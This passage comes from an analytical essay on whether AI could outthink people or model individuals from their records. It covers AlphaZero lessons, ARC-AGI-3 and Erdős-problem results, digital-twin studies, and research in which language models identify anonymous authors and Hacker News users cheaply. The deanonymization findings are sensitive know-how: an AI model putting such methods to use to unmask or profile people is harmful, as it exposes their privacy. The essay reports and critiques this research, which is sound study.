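Each stage had four puzzles per concept, so these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. This is a large gain from a handful of examples, but the sample is small. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier.

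In one of the puzzles they learned from, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's ended up, which seems to save time. But the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, and in one line that weakness let White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move clever. Each part of the plan was familiar, but combining them against the usual rules of thumb was new.

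Other lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed a related one afterwards, rejecting a quiet pawn advance because it left Black with extra material. Schut and colleagues noticed that players sometimes wrote AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. They suspect that the players fell back on old habits instead of applying the new idea.

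The experiment fits Deutsch's claim that people can understand whatever another mind understands, and it counts against the view that a superhuman program's reasons must be beyond us. But it tested only ideas already selected as teachable, so it can't show that people could learn the rest. Nor did the grandmasters come to play like AlphaZero. Being able to follow an idea when someone shows it to you doesn't mean you can find it in an unfamiliar position with the clock running.

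### What a child hears and what a model reads

The games suggest that programs can reach excellent judgement while learning very inefficiently, and language models seem to do the same. Warstadt and colleagues, who organised a contest called the BabyLM Challenge in 2023, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. A hundred million words is about 130 million tokens. Alibaba states in its technical report on its model Qwen3 (2025) that the first stage of training used 36 trillion tokens, which is about 280,000 times as many and would take a child about 3.6 million years to hear at the same pace.

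We can't conclude that children learn 280,000 times more efficiently, because a child and the model are not learning the same thing. The model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine, while a child learns to speak. The child also gets a great deal of information that isn't in the words. She sees the dog while her father says "dog", and people correct or misunderstand her when she says something wrong. Evolution has also given her a brain suited to the task, a form of prior training that the word count leaves out.

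The BabyLM Challenge tried to remove some of these differences by asking teams to train models on no more text than a child encounters. The best entries did well on grammar tests and outscored some models trained on far more text. But no model trained on so little text can reason or hold a conversation like a thirteen-year-old, so given equal amounts of text, the child has the quality advantage in most things we care about.

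Today's models make up the difference with more text, and good human text may run out. Genewein and colleagues think developers could overcome this shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data they generate themselves, through interaction with simulations and the real world. AlphaGo Zero also learned from data it generated itself, and these models would likewise need a quick and reliable check of which attempts had worked.

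### Learning an unfamiliar game

A model that learned inefficiently during training may still learn new things quickly once trained. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests this directly with small interactive games that are new to the system and come without instructions. The system has to work out what its actions do, infer the goal and then reach it. People can solve all of the games, and a system scores higher the fewer actions it uses relative to them. Even a store of every published fact would give little advantage, and trying thousands of random actions lowers the score.

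When ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about half a per cent. In September the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what information its model keeps available during a long task.

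The lower score is the better one for comparing models. The same model got both scores, but nearly all the mistakes that had lowered its score with the standard software disappeared when it had better software for handling its notes and history. So the weakness was largely in memory, although it looked like one in reasoning. The accountant with a thousand tax rulings had the same problem.

These scores make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat what their training covered. They don't show that the models learn better than people, since even a perfect score would only match capable human players. The model had also trained on trillions of tokens and had perhaps practiced on many similar games. A child can learn a new game with much less experience.

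### Open problems in mathematics

To find thinking that goes beyond ours, we need questions that people have been unable to answer. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős from 68 that were still open. By September 2026, AI had solved two within the benchmark's fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total.

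Both numbers are impressive in that no person had solved those problems. The increase from two to five suggests that more search helps, but each solution cost over $44,000. That price will probably fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, $220,000 worth of attempts would cost about $215 after five years. But 63 problems remained unsolved even with the extra attempts. If their difficulty rises as steeply as that of larger Hex boards, cheaper search alone will take a long time to solve the hardest ones.

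Solving a problem doesn't by itself show whether the solution came from wide knowledge, long search or a new idea. We have a fairly good answer for one result, because a mathematician has gone through the proof and compared it with earlier work. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved number 728 on a public list of Erdős's problems. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nat Sothanaphan then translated it into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

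The problem is about when one product of factorials divides another (the factorial of 4, for instance, is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4). The proof goes roughly like this:

1. It turns the problem into a question about two counts. One is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*, and the other is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m* + *k*. The aim is to find cases where the second number divides the first even though *k* is fairly large, growing in proportion to the logarithm of *m*.
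2. It treats each prime number separately. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times a prime *p* divides the first count equals the number of carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and 11 + 11 involves two carries. There are 20 ways to choose 3 things from 6, and 20 is indeed divisible by 2 exactly twice.
3. It shows by counting that every range from *M* to 2*M*, once *M* is large enough, contains some *m* that produces plenty of carries for all the relevant primes at once, while none of the next *k* numbers contains an unusually high power of one of those primes.
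4. For such an *m*, the first count has all the prime factors it needs, so the second divides it.

Kummer's theorem is standard, and so is the technique of proving that something exists by counting the cases where it fails. Sothanaphan notes that the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance on closely related questions. The problem had also received little attention, partly because Erdős's wording was unclear and people had only recently settled what he probably meant. The result therefore seems to have come from applying wide knowledge to a neglected question and searching for the details that made it fit. A good specialist with the right papers could plausibly have found it.

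The proof fits known methods to a new problem. Much human research does the same, so this doesn't make the proof a lesser achievement than much of what mathematicians publish. But it does make the proof weak evidence that the AI thinks better than people do, and nobody has tested how a specialist would do on this problem with an equal amount of thinking.

This result is a poor guide to those from later in 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI proof about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite values in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems generated in a single batch, many of them with Lean proofs. Finally, they mention "candidate" refutations of a central conjecture about how long certain computations must take, a question that is not yet settled. The Next Web reported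 in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI published the manuscripts in October and acknowledged that those without a formal check could contain errors.

A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about whether an argument is valid, provided that the Lean statement matches what mathematicians meant. It doesn't show how the system found the proof. A proof found on the first attempt looks the same as one found after a million. To tell them apart, mathematicians would need to know how many attempts failed and how much computing each one used, and they would need time to compare the ideas with those in the literature. If several hundred manuscripts arrived at once, that comparison could take years.

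## Could all recorded text and conversation yield a model of each person?

Some writers expect the records people leave to be enough to model almost everyone individually, so that an AI could predict what a particular person will say or do. The AI would have to rely mostly on those records, whereas AlphaZero could produce its own training data by playing against itself. Such models would be a data advantage, useful in a negotiation or an election, though knowing how someone thinks does not guarantee being able to persuade them.

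### From text to a person

The argument that the records would be enough has four steps:

1. What people write and say carries traces of their beliefs, habits and weaknesses.
2. A system trained to predict text must learn what kind of person produces it, because that helps it predict what comes next.
3. Given one person's full record, the system could narrow its picture from a kind of person to that individual.
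4. It could then predict what that person would say or do.

The way language models are trained gives good reason to think that they learn about kinds of people. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. Suppose the next sentence mentions a tram. In training, a model that missed the clue might give the word "tram" a probability of 1%, while a model that had inferred the city might give it 20% and receive a much smaller penalty. Training therefore favours parameter changes that make such inferences possible.

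Identifying an individual is harder than identifying a kind of person, since many people commute in Melbourne, though a few more facts can be enough. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that the combination of zip code, date of birth and gender is unique for 87 per cent of Americans. But someone who knew only those three facts about a woman would have little idea how she would answer a question about immigration. A system can be good at identifying people and bad at predicting what they will do, or the reverse.

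A record of someone's words is also an imperfect guide to their actions, because people exaggerate, leave out what embarrasses them and change their minds. Predicting how someone's whole life will turn out may be even harder than predicting their actions.

### Harari's equation

The best-known version of the idea comes from a speech that the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, put it as an equation:

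B × C × D = AHH

Harari argued that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data equals the ability to hack humans. By hacking a person, he meant understanding her better than she understands herself, so that one can predict and manipulate her feelings and decisions. He suggested that a country might become a "data-colony" without an invasion if somebody in San Francisco or Beijing had the entire medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in it. He thought that AI far more primitive than superintelligence would be enough to upset the global balance.

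Multiplying the three quantities makes sense, because plenty of one is little use without the others. Harari notes that neither the Gestapo nor the KGB could hack millions of people, because they lacked the biological knowledge, data and computing power. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar point about wiretaps in *AI and Mass Spying* (2023). Governments have long been able to tap phones, but somebody had to listen to each conversation and make sense of it. A language model can summarise millions of conversations and sort them by topic, which removes that limit.

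However, the equation is a slogan rather than a measured law. Neither biological knowledge nor the ability to hack a human has a unit, so no experiment could show that the three factors multiply. Taken literally, the equation also seems false. It implies that the ability would be zero without biological knowledge, yet GPT-4 located the Melbourne commuter without measuring anything about her body. It also implies that doubling the data would always double the ability, but predictions of a person can't get better than perfect.

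### Who holds the records

Very different people control the various parts of "all recorded text and conversation". Anyone with an internet connection can collect public text, such as forum posts, reviews and articles, and AI developers have already trained their models on much of it. Public text covers people very unevenly. One person may have posted every day for twenty years, while her neighbour has never written anything public.

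Private messages are mostly on the servers of the companies that carry them. These companies can usually read the messages they store, unless they use end-to-end encryption, which gives only the users the key. Governments can demand the messages through the courts or obtain them secretly, and criminals can steal them, but an AI developer can't simply download another company's archive. Each company also has only some of a person's messages, since people may use one company for email, another for chat and a third for work.

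Conversations with chatbots are a newer and often revealing private record. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (2026), Grant Blashki, a doctor at the University of Melbourne, describes how ChatGPT summarised his year from 909 conversations. It picked out three themes (AI tools for general practice, planetary health and creative time with his family) and drew a picture of objects from his life that he found uncomfortably accurate. This shows how much information one company can accumulate about a regular user. But he had typed all of the material himself, and a good summary of what someone has said doesn't show that the system can predict what he will do.

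Most of what people have ever said was never recorded, and nobody can recover it. Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2007 that people speak about 16,000 words a day, nearly six million a year. Schneier pointed out in 2023 that voice assistants were already listening all the time, although their makers were not yet saving the conversations. Phone and speaker makers could start saving them, and a government could require it. Until that happens, even an AI with access to every archive would lack most of what people tell their friends and families.

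### Estimating traits

The easiest task is to estimate a general trait, such as a person's age or how outgoing she is. In a 2015 paper, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell trained a program to predict the results of a personality questionnaire from the Facebook pages a person had "liked", using data from about 86,000 volunteers. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the questionnaire results, compared with 0.49 for estimates by the volunteers' friends. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the program could tell which of two people was more outgoing about 69 per cent of the time, and a friend about 66 per cent of the time. With ten likes the program did better than a typical colleague, but it needed about 300 to do better than a spouse.

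This comparison treats what people say about themselves as the truth, so it can't show that a computer knows them better than they know themselves. Staab and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested language models in 2023. They asked models to infer eight attributes, including income, occupation and place of birth, from 520 Reddit profiles. The best model was right about 85 per cent of the time on its first guess and 95 per cent within three guesses. It cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took about 1/240 of the time.

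However, Staab and colleagues made the answer key by reading the profiles and recording whatever they could infer. The score therefore measures how well the models agreed with careful human readers about attributes those readers could find. This is strong evidence that the models are faster and cheaper than human readers, but we can learn little from it about whether they can find what a good reader would miss.

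For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues collected much richer material. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, asking about their childhoods, families, work and views on society. The participants then answered a set of questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. Park and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. For this version, they gave the interviews and survey answers to Claude Opus 5.5, a model Anthropic released in September 2026, and had it complete a personality test as each participant would.

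The model's estimates missed the participants' scores by an average of 0.47 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Guessing the average score for everyone would have missed by 0.65, and the participants' own second results differed from their first by 0.30. So the model's error was about halfway between the error from ignoring individual differences and the participants' own inconsistency.

### Naming the author

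Naming the author of an anonymous text is harder, because there may be millions of candidates. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave what remained to an AI system with web access. It correctly named 226 of the 338, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

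Lermen and colleagues accept that profiles whose owners had linked them to their real names were much easier to identify than most, since these people had not tried hard to stay anonymous. They also think that the models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but at a lower cost. If so, the systems have an advantage in speed and copying, but not in quality. The amount of data mattered a great deal. When Lermen and colleagues matched people's comments across different film forums, they could link only 3 per cent of those who had mentioned a single film in both places, against 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Both figures are for a system set to be right in 90 per cent of the matches it proposed.

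Newer models can often recognise a writer without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55 per cent of about 15,000 reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The conference had never made public the reviews or who wrote them, so the model could not have memorised them. One of the researchers, who had helped to chair the conference, ran this part of the study himself.

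The model also named the account behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. It named 69 per cent when the commenter had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent when the commenter had not posted there. Desai and colleagues also had the model rate how familiar it was with each conference reviewer. It identified 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none by people it rated as unknown. Such models therefore seem to have learned a lot about many individual writers from public text, and almost nothing about people who rarely write in public.

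Desai and colleagues then tested whether a model could imitate the people it recognised. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, had it write two comments in that person's style, and asked the same model to identify the supposed author. Opus 5.5 had rated 166 of the accounts as familiar and recognised them from real comments. It named the right person from at least one imitation for 74 of these, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor recognised.

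This is the most direct sign that ordinary training can produce something like an individual model. But the same program wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not convince a friend of the person imitated. A convincing imitation of someone's style may also contain opinions she does not hold.

### Predicting answers

A proper test of an individual model compares its predictions with what the person actually says. Researchers usually do this with a digital twin, a language model given data on one person and asked to answer as that person would. In their 2024 version, Park and colleagues gave a model each participant's full interview and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey about people's lives and opinions. The questions had between three and four possible answers on average.

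The twins chose the same answer as their human counterparts 68.85 per cent of the time, while random guessing would have succeeded 27 per cent of the time. But the participants were not perfectly consistent either. When they took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Some had changed their minds, and others had perhaps never had a settled opinion. No predictor can match all of a person's answers if some of them are partly a matter of chance, and the best accuracy that any predictor could reach is called the noise ceiling. Park and colleagues used people's own consistency as an estimate of it, and divided:

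68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Out of 177 questions, a typical participant gave the same answer twice to about 144, and her twin matched about 122 of her answers. The widely reported figure of 85 per cent is the second number divided by the first, not the share of answers the twin got right. A twin given only her age, gender, race and political views matched about 102, so the interview closed roughly half of the remaining gap to 144.

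The ceiling on prediction may be higher than people's own consistency. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" nine times in ten, depending on her mood. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a predictor that always says "yes" will be right 90 per cent of the time. If every question were like this, the twins would have reached about 77 per cent of the ceiling instead of 85 per cent. If she instead has fixed answers to most questions and tosses a coin on the rest, the ceiling equals her own consistency. Two rounds of answers can't distinguish these cases.

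The interviews helped mainly through what people said in them, and a fifth of the text worked almost as well as all of it. In the revised version, the interview twins matched 69.4 per cent of answers with the full transcript and 67.1 per cent after the researchers had randomly removed four fifths of it. Five times as much text therefore added only about two percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Harari's equation. Park and colleagues found that the transcripts stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a student probably has no supervisor at work.

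Replacing each transcript with a list of the facts in it removed the participant's own wording but lowered the score only to 68.7 per cent. Wording matters much more for identifying an author. Desai and colleagues had an AI rewrite private reviews, contributed by some of them and two students, in a different style but with the same content. The share that two leading models could attribute to the right author fell from about 41 per cent to about 15 per cent. A model can therefore be very good at recognising someone's writing without having much information that would help it predict that person's answers.

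The twins also did badly at predicting choices with money at stake. In five economic games, participants decided such things as how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the revised twins built from interviews, surveys or both had an error of 0.28 or 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own repeated choices differed by only 0.21. People were therefore consistent enough for better predictions to be possible, but the two-hour interviews and questionnaires did not make the twins more accurate than the average. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show people's values but not how they act when they stand to gain.

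*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, adds that matching recorded answers is a deliberately narrow test. It does not show whether a twin could pass for the person in conversation, whether a close friend would accept it, or whether it would still be accurate in five years.

### The mega-study

The largest test of digital twins gave a much less impressive result. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personalities, abilities and preferences. Peng and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 all of each person's earlier answers and asked it the same new questions.

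They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin missed by one sixth of the range and scored 0.833. For each question, they also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones.

| What the predictions used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
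| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model, with no facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model and answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Digital twins given hundreds of a person's answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 facts such as age, income and party. The extra answers did raise the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, but only to about 0.20. If answers are normally distributed, a twin with that correlation can predict which of two people will give the higher answer about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, because the model kept reverting towards the answer it would give for anyone.

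Peng and colleagues use an example to explain why the correlation improved while the accuracy hardly changed. Two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, missing each by one point. A model given all their data might predict 3 and 5, which still misses each by one point but correctly identifies who feels less in control.

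### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference comes from how the studies measured accuracy. Park's 85 per cent is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, while the correlation of 0.20 is not. According to Peng and colleagues, earlier researchers tested twins from the same dataset on questions held back from the original surveys, and the twins reached 88 per cent on a ratio like Park's. Very similar twins can therefore score as well as Park's on that ratio and still show a correlation as weak as Peng's.

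Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Almost everyone rates honesty higher than visits to the dentist, so a model that gave the same typical answers for everyone would correlate highly with each person's answers without any information about that person. In Park's revised personality test, twins given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73, although their average error was the same as from giving everyone the average score. Peng's correlation compares different people on the same question, so giving everyone the typical answer would not raise it.

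The questions also differed. The General Social Survey covers people's circumstances and long-held opinions, which a life-story interview also covers. Peng and colleagues often asked for reactions to something new. Their twins showed the "default effect", the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic version.

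Noise in people's answers is unlikely to explain the rest. Even if people's own answers to Peng's questions had correlated at only 0.5 from one occasion to the next, dividing by that figure would give a normalised correlation of only about 0.39. The difference between interviews and questionnaires is not a good explanation either, because in Park's revised study, twins built from surveys did as well on the General Social Survey as twins built from interviews.

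Better models may help. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but none of the set-ups they tested reached a correlation above 0.23. Park and colleagues later used Opus 5.5 to check Peng's complaint that twins resemble the underlying model more than the person. Twins given only demographic facts agreed with a generic answer 75 per cent of the time and with the person 61 per cent. Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic answer 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent. The person agreed with herself 80 per cent of the time.

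That is good evidence that a rich record can yield a model of a specific person's stated opinions. But the check used the General Social Survey, so it does not show that Opus 5.5 would do any better on the new situations in Peng's test. An opponent in a negotiation or a war is usually reacting to something new, so Peng's test is more relevant to strategic power.

### Why groups are easier than individuals

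Some uses of prediction don't require a model of each person. If 60 per cent of a town will vote for a candidate, a forecaster who says "60 per cent" is exactly right about the town. If she knows nothing else about a single voter, her best guess is that he will vote for the candidate, and she will be wrong four times in ten.

A group's average answer is easier to predict than one person's answer because individual differences cancel out in an average. Suppose that each person's answer on some scale differs from the group's true average by a random amount, typically σ. The average answer of *n* people then typically differs from the true average by only σ/√*n*, which is about 3 per cent of σ for 1,000 people. A forecaster predicting the average can therefore ignore the differences between people that a model of an individual has to capture.

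*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that used no interviews or individual records. On opinion surveys, it correctly predicted the direction in which groups differed about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. Overall, only about 6 in every 100 simulated answers would have to change for their distribution to match the real one. On a separate set of questions held back from training, the error was 4.5 in 100, compared with 5.6 when every group was assumed to match the national figures. Most of the accuracy on those questions therefore came from knowing the national figures.

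Averaging removes only errors that differ from one person to the next. If all the twins lean the same way, their average does too, and adding another thousand built on the same model would not correct it. Peng's twins, for example, were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts and more willing to accept hiring by algorithm. Across all the outcomes, their average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

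## Why people remain hard to predict

The digital twins in these studies had to predict how people would answer questions. Someone trying to gain power through predictions usually needs to know what people will do, perhaps years from now and after events that aren't yet in any record. More records would improve some of these predictions and better thinking would improve others, but some errors would remain no matter how much an AI knew or how well it thought.

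### How children's lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which organisers gave many research teams the same records and asked them to predict the same events. The records came from a long-running study of thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Its staff interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and the children, visited their homes and tested their vocabulary. The data given to the teams covered the children's lives up to age nine and contained 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

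The study had also collected data at age 15 but had not yet released it to outsiders. The teams had to predict six things from this later data: the child's school grades, the child's grit (roughly, perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much trouble it had affording basic needs, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Each team saw the outcomes for half of the families and made predictions for the others. The organisers scored the predictions with this formula:

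*R*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − Σ(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / Σ(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ȳ*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the outcome for family *i*, *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the team's prediction, and *ȳ* is the average among the families whose outcomes the team had seen. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for every family scores about 0.

The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. A simple statistical model did almost as well as the best teams, and better than many of the others, using four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself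 (or something close to it) at age nine.

The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them helped very little. So one team's poor choice of method probably doesn't explain the failure. But all the teams learned from the same records of the same few thousand families, and an untried method might have done better.

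### Where the errors come from

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the Challenge's best model had predicted.

They divide the error in any such prediction into two parts:

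E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))<sup>2</sup>] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])<sup>2</sup>]

*Y* is a child's grade, *X* is everything on record about the child, *f*(*X*) is the prediction and E means the average. The first part, which they call irreducible error, is how much grades differ among children with identical records. The second part, learning error, is how far the prediction is from the average grade of children with that record.

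Suppose half of the children with a certain record get a grade of 2 and the other half get a 4. The best possible prediction is 3, which is wrong by one point every time, so the average squared error is 1. A model that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 1.25. Better thinking could remove the extra 0.25, but not the rest, because nothing in the record distinguishes the two groups.

The interviews gave examples of what the records had left out. Bella was a friendly child with two employed parents, but her father died after the last of the data used for the predictions. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Three other children's grades were also far from the prediction, on a scale from 1 to 4:

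| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the family described | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took his online classes in the basement that term and often played video games there | Nothing that anyone could have recorded by age nine |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents helped her get into a better one | Questions about her wider social network |
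| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was much worse than "not very close", the lowest answer on the survey | A finer scale |

These explanations come from people looking back, and many children lose a parent without dropping out of school. The interviews therefore illustrate different kinds of error but don't measure how much each contributes.

"More data" can mean more people or more facts about each person, and Lundberg and colleagues point out that the two have different effects. Adding children to the study would reduce learning error, but children with identical records would still differ as much as before. Adding facts would separate some of those children, but it could make learning harder because the number of possible records grows so quickly. Even if every variable were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2<sup>12,942</sup> possible records, and the teams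 had grades for only 2,121 children. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and considered them only singly and in pairs, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities.

Better thinking could help here. Someone who knew in advance which few facts matter, and how they combine, could learn a lot from 2,121 children. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone knows this about how lives develop. An AI might work it out, but we can't tell from the Challenge how much that would improve the predictions, because it measured only the total error and not its two parts.

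*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues against dividing error permanently into reducible and irreducible parts, because the division depends on which information the predictor has. For example, if Bella's father died of an illness, his medical records might have given some warning. Lundberg and colleagues would agree that different records change how much error is irreducible. But records made when Bella was nine could hardly have shown that Charles would move to the basement for one term six years later.

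### Predicting deaths from national records

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues later used data on far more people in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024). They built a model called life2vec from Denmark's national registers, which record the jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital visits of about six million people. They turned each person's records into something like a text, in which an event such as a diagnosis or a salary payment became a short sentence of codes, with the date and the person's age attached.

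The model has the same kind of architecture as a language model. Savcisens and colleagues first trained it to fill in codes they had hidden, much as a language model predicts missing words. It learned, for example, to put 100 income levels in the right order, though nobody had told it that they were amounts of money. The researchers then trained it on records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would survive the next four years. On a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41, 11 per cent better than the older methods they tried.

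Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reports that the model was more than 78 per cent accurate. That figure is for a balanced sample, which gives the people who died as much weight as the people who survived. More than 95 per cent of people this age survived the four years, so a program that always predicted survival would be right more than 95 per cent of the time in the real population, but only half the time on a balanced sample. The model therefore did better than chance, but the figure doesn't mean that 78 per cent of the people it predicted would die actually died.

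The difference matters in any search for something rare. Imagine a government that wants to find officials who will leak secrets, and suppose that 1 per cent of them will. It has a predictor with 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of the leakers, and 90 per cent specificity, meaning that it clears 90 per cent of everyone else. Out of 10,000 officials:

- 100 are leakers, and the predictor flags 90 of them.
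- 9,900 are not, and the predictor flags 990 of them.
- Only 90 of the 1,080 people it flags are leakers, or about 8 per cent.

We can do the same calculation for life2vec if we assume it was right about 78 per cent of both those who died and those who survived. Even if 5 per cent of people died, only about 16 per cent of its predictions of death would have been correct.

Such a predictor can still be useful. The government has narrowed its search from 10,000 people to 1,080 and missed only ten leakers, which helps a lot if it has a cheap and accurate way to check those 1,080. But if it dismissed everyone on the list, it would lose eleven loyal officials for every leaker. For half of the flagged people to be leakers, the predictor would have to clear about 99.1 per cent of all loyal officials.

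Savcisens and colleagues present their result as more hopeful than that of the Fragile Families Challenge, and their result does suggest that learning from millions of people helps. But death in middle age depends heavily on age and illness, which the registers cover well, and the two projects measured accuracy differently. We therefore can't tell how much the extra data would have improved predictions of school grades or evictions. People with longer records weren't much easier to predict either. The 2023 preprint, *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, lists the causes of five deaths among people the model had rated very likely to survive: two accidents, a brain cancer, a cervical cancer and a heart attack.

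Newer methods don't always improve predictions. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2026) reported a comparison of twelve statistical and machine-learning models that used more than 150 variables to predict deaths among participants in a large American survey. The models were fairly good at identifying who was at higher risk, but the machine-learning models were about as accurate as the classical ones. This suggests that the choice among existing methods matters little for data of this kind, though a very different method might still do better.

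### What people would have done otherwise

To influence people, an AI has to compare what they would do if it made an offer, a threat or an argument with what they would do if it left them alone. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, first circulated in September 2025, that existing records are often not enough to make such comparisons, no matter how many records there are. Each person is observed in only one of the two situations, so nobody sees what she would have done in the other.

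Suppose a party wants to know how many people in a town would vote if a campaigner visited all of them. Campaigners have visited 40 per cent of the town, and 70 per cent of those people voted, which is 28 per cent of the town. The party can't tell from its records how many of the other 60 per cent would have voted after a visit. It could be none or all of them, so the answer is somewhere between 28 and 88 per cent. Collecting the same records from a thousand more towns would not narrow this range if campaigners visited only 40 per cent of people there too.

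An analyst can narrow the range by assuming that the people without visits would have responded exactly like the others, which gives an answer of 70 per cent. But campaigners may have visited the people who were most likely to open the door, who may also be more likely to vote. A weaker assumption is that the two groups would differ by no more than ten percentage points, which gives a range from 64 to 76 per cent. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions.

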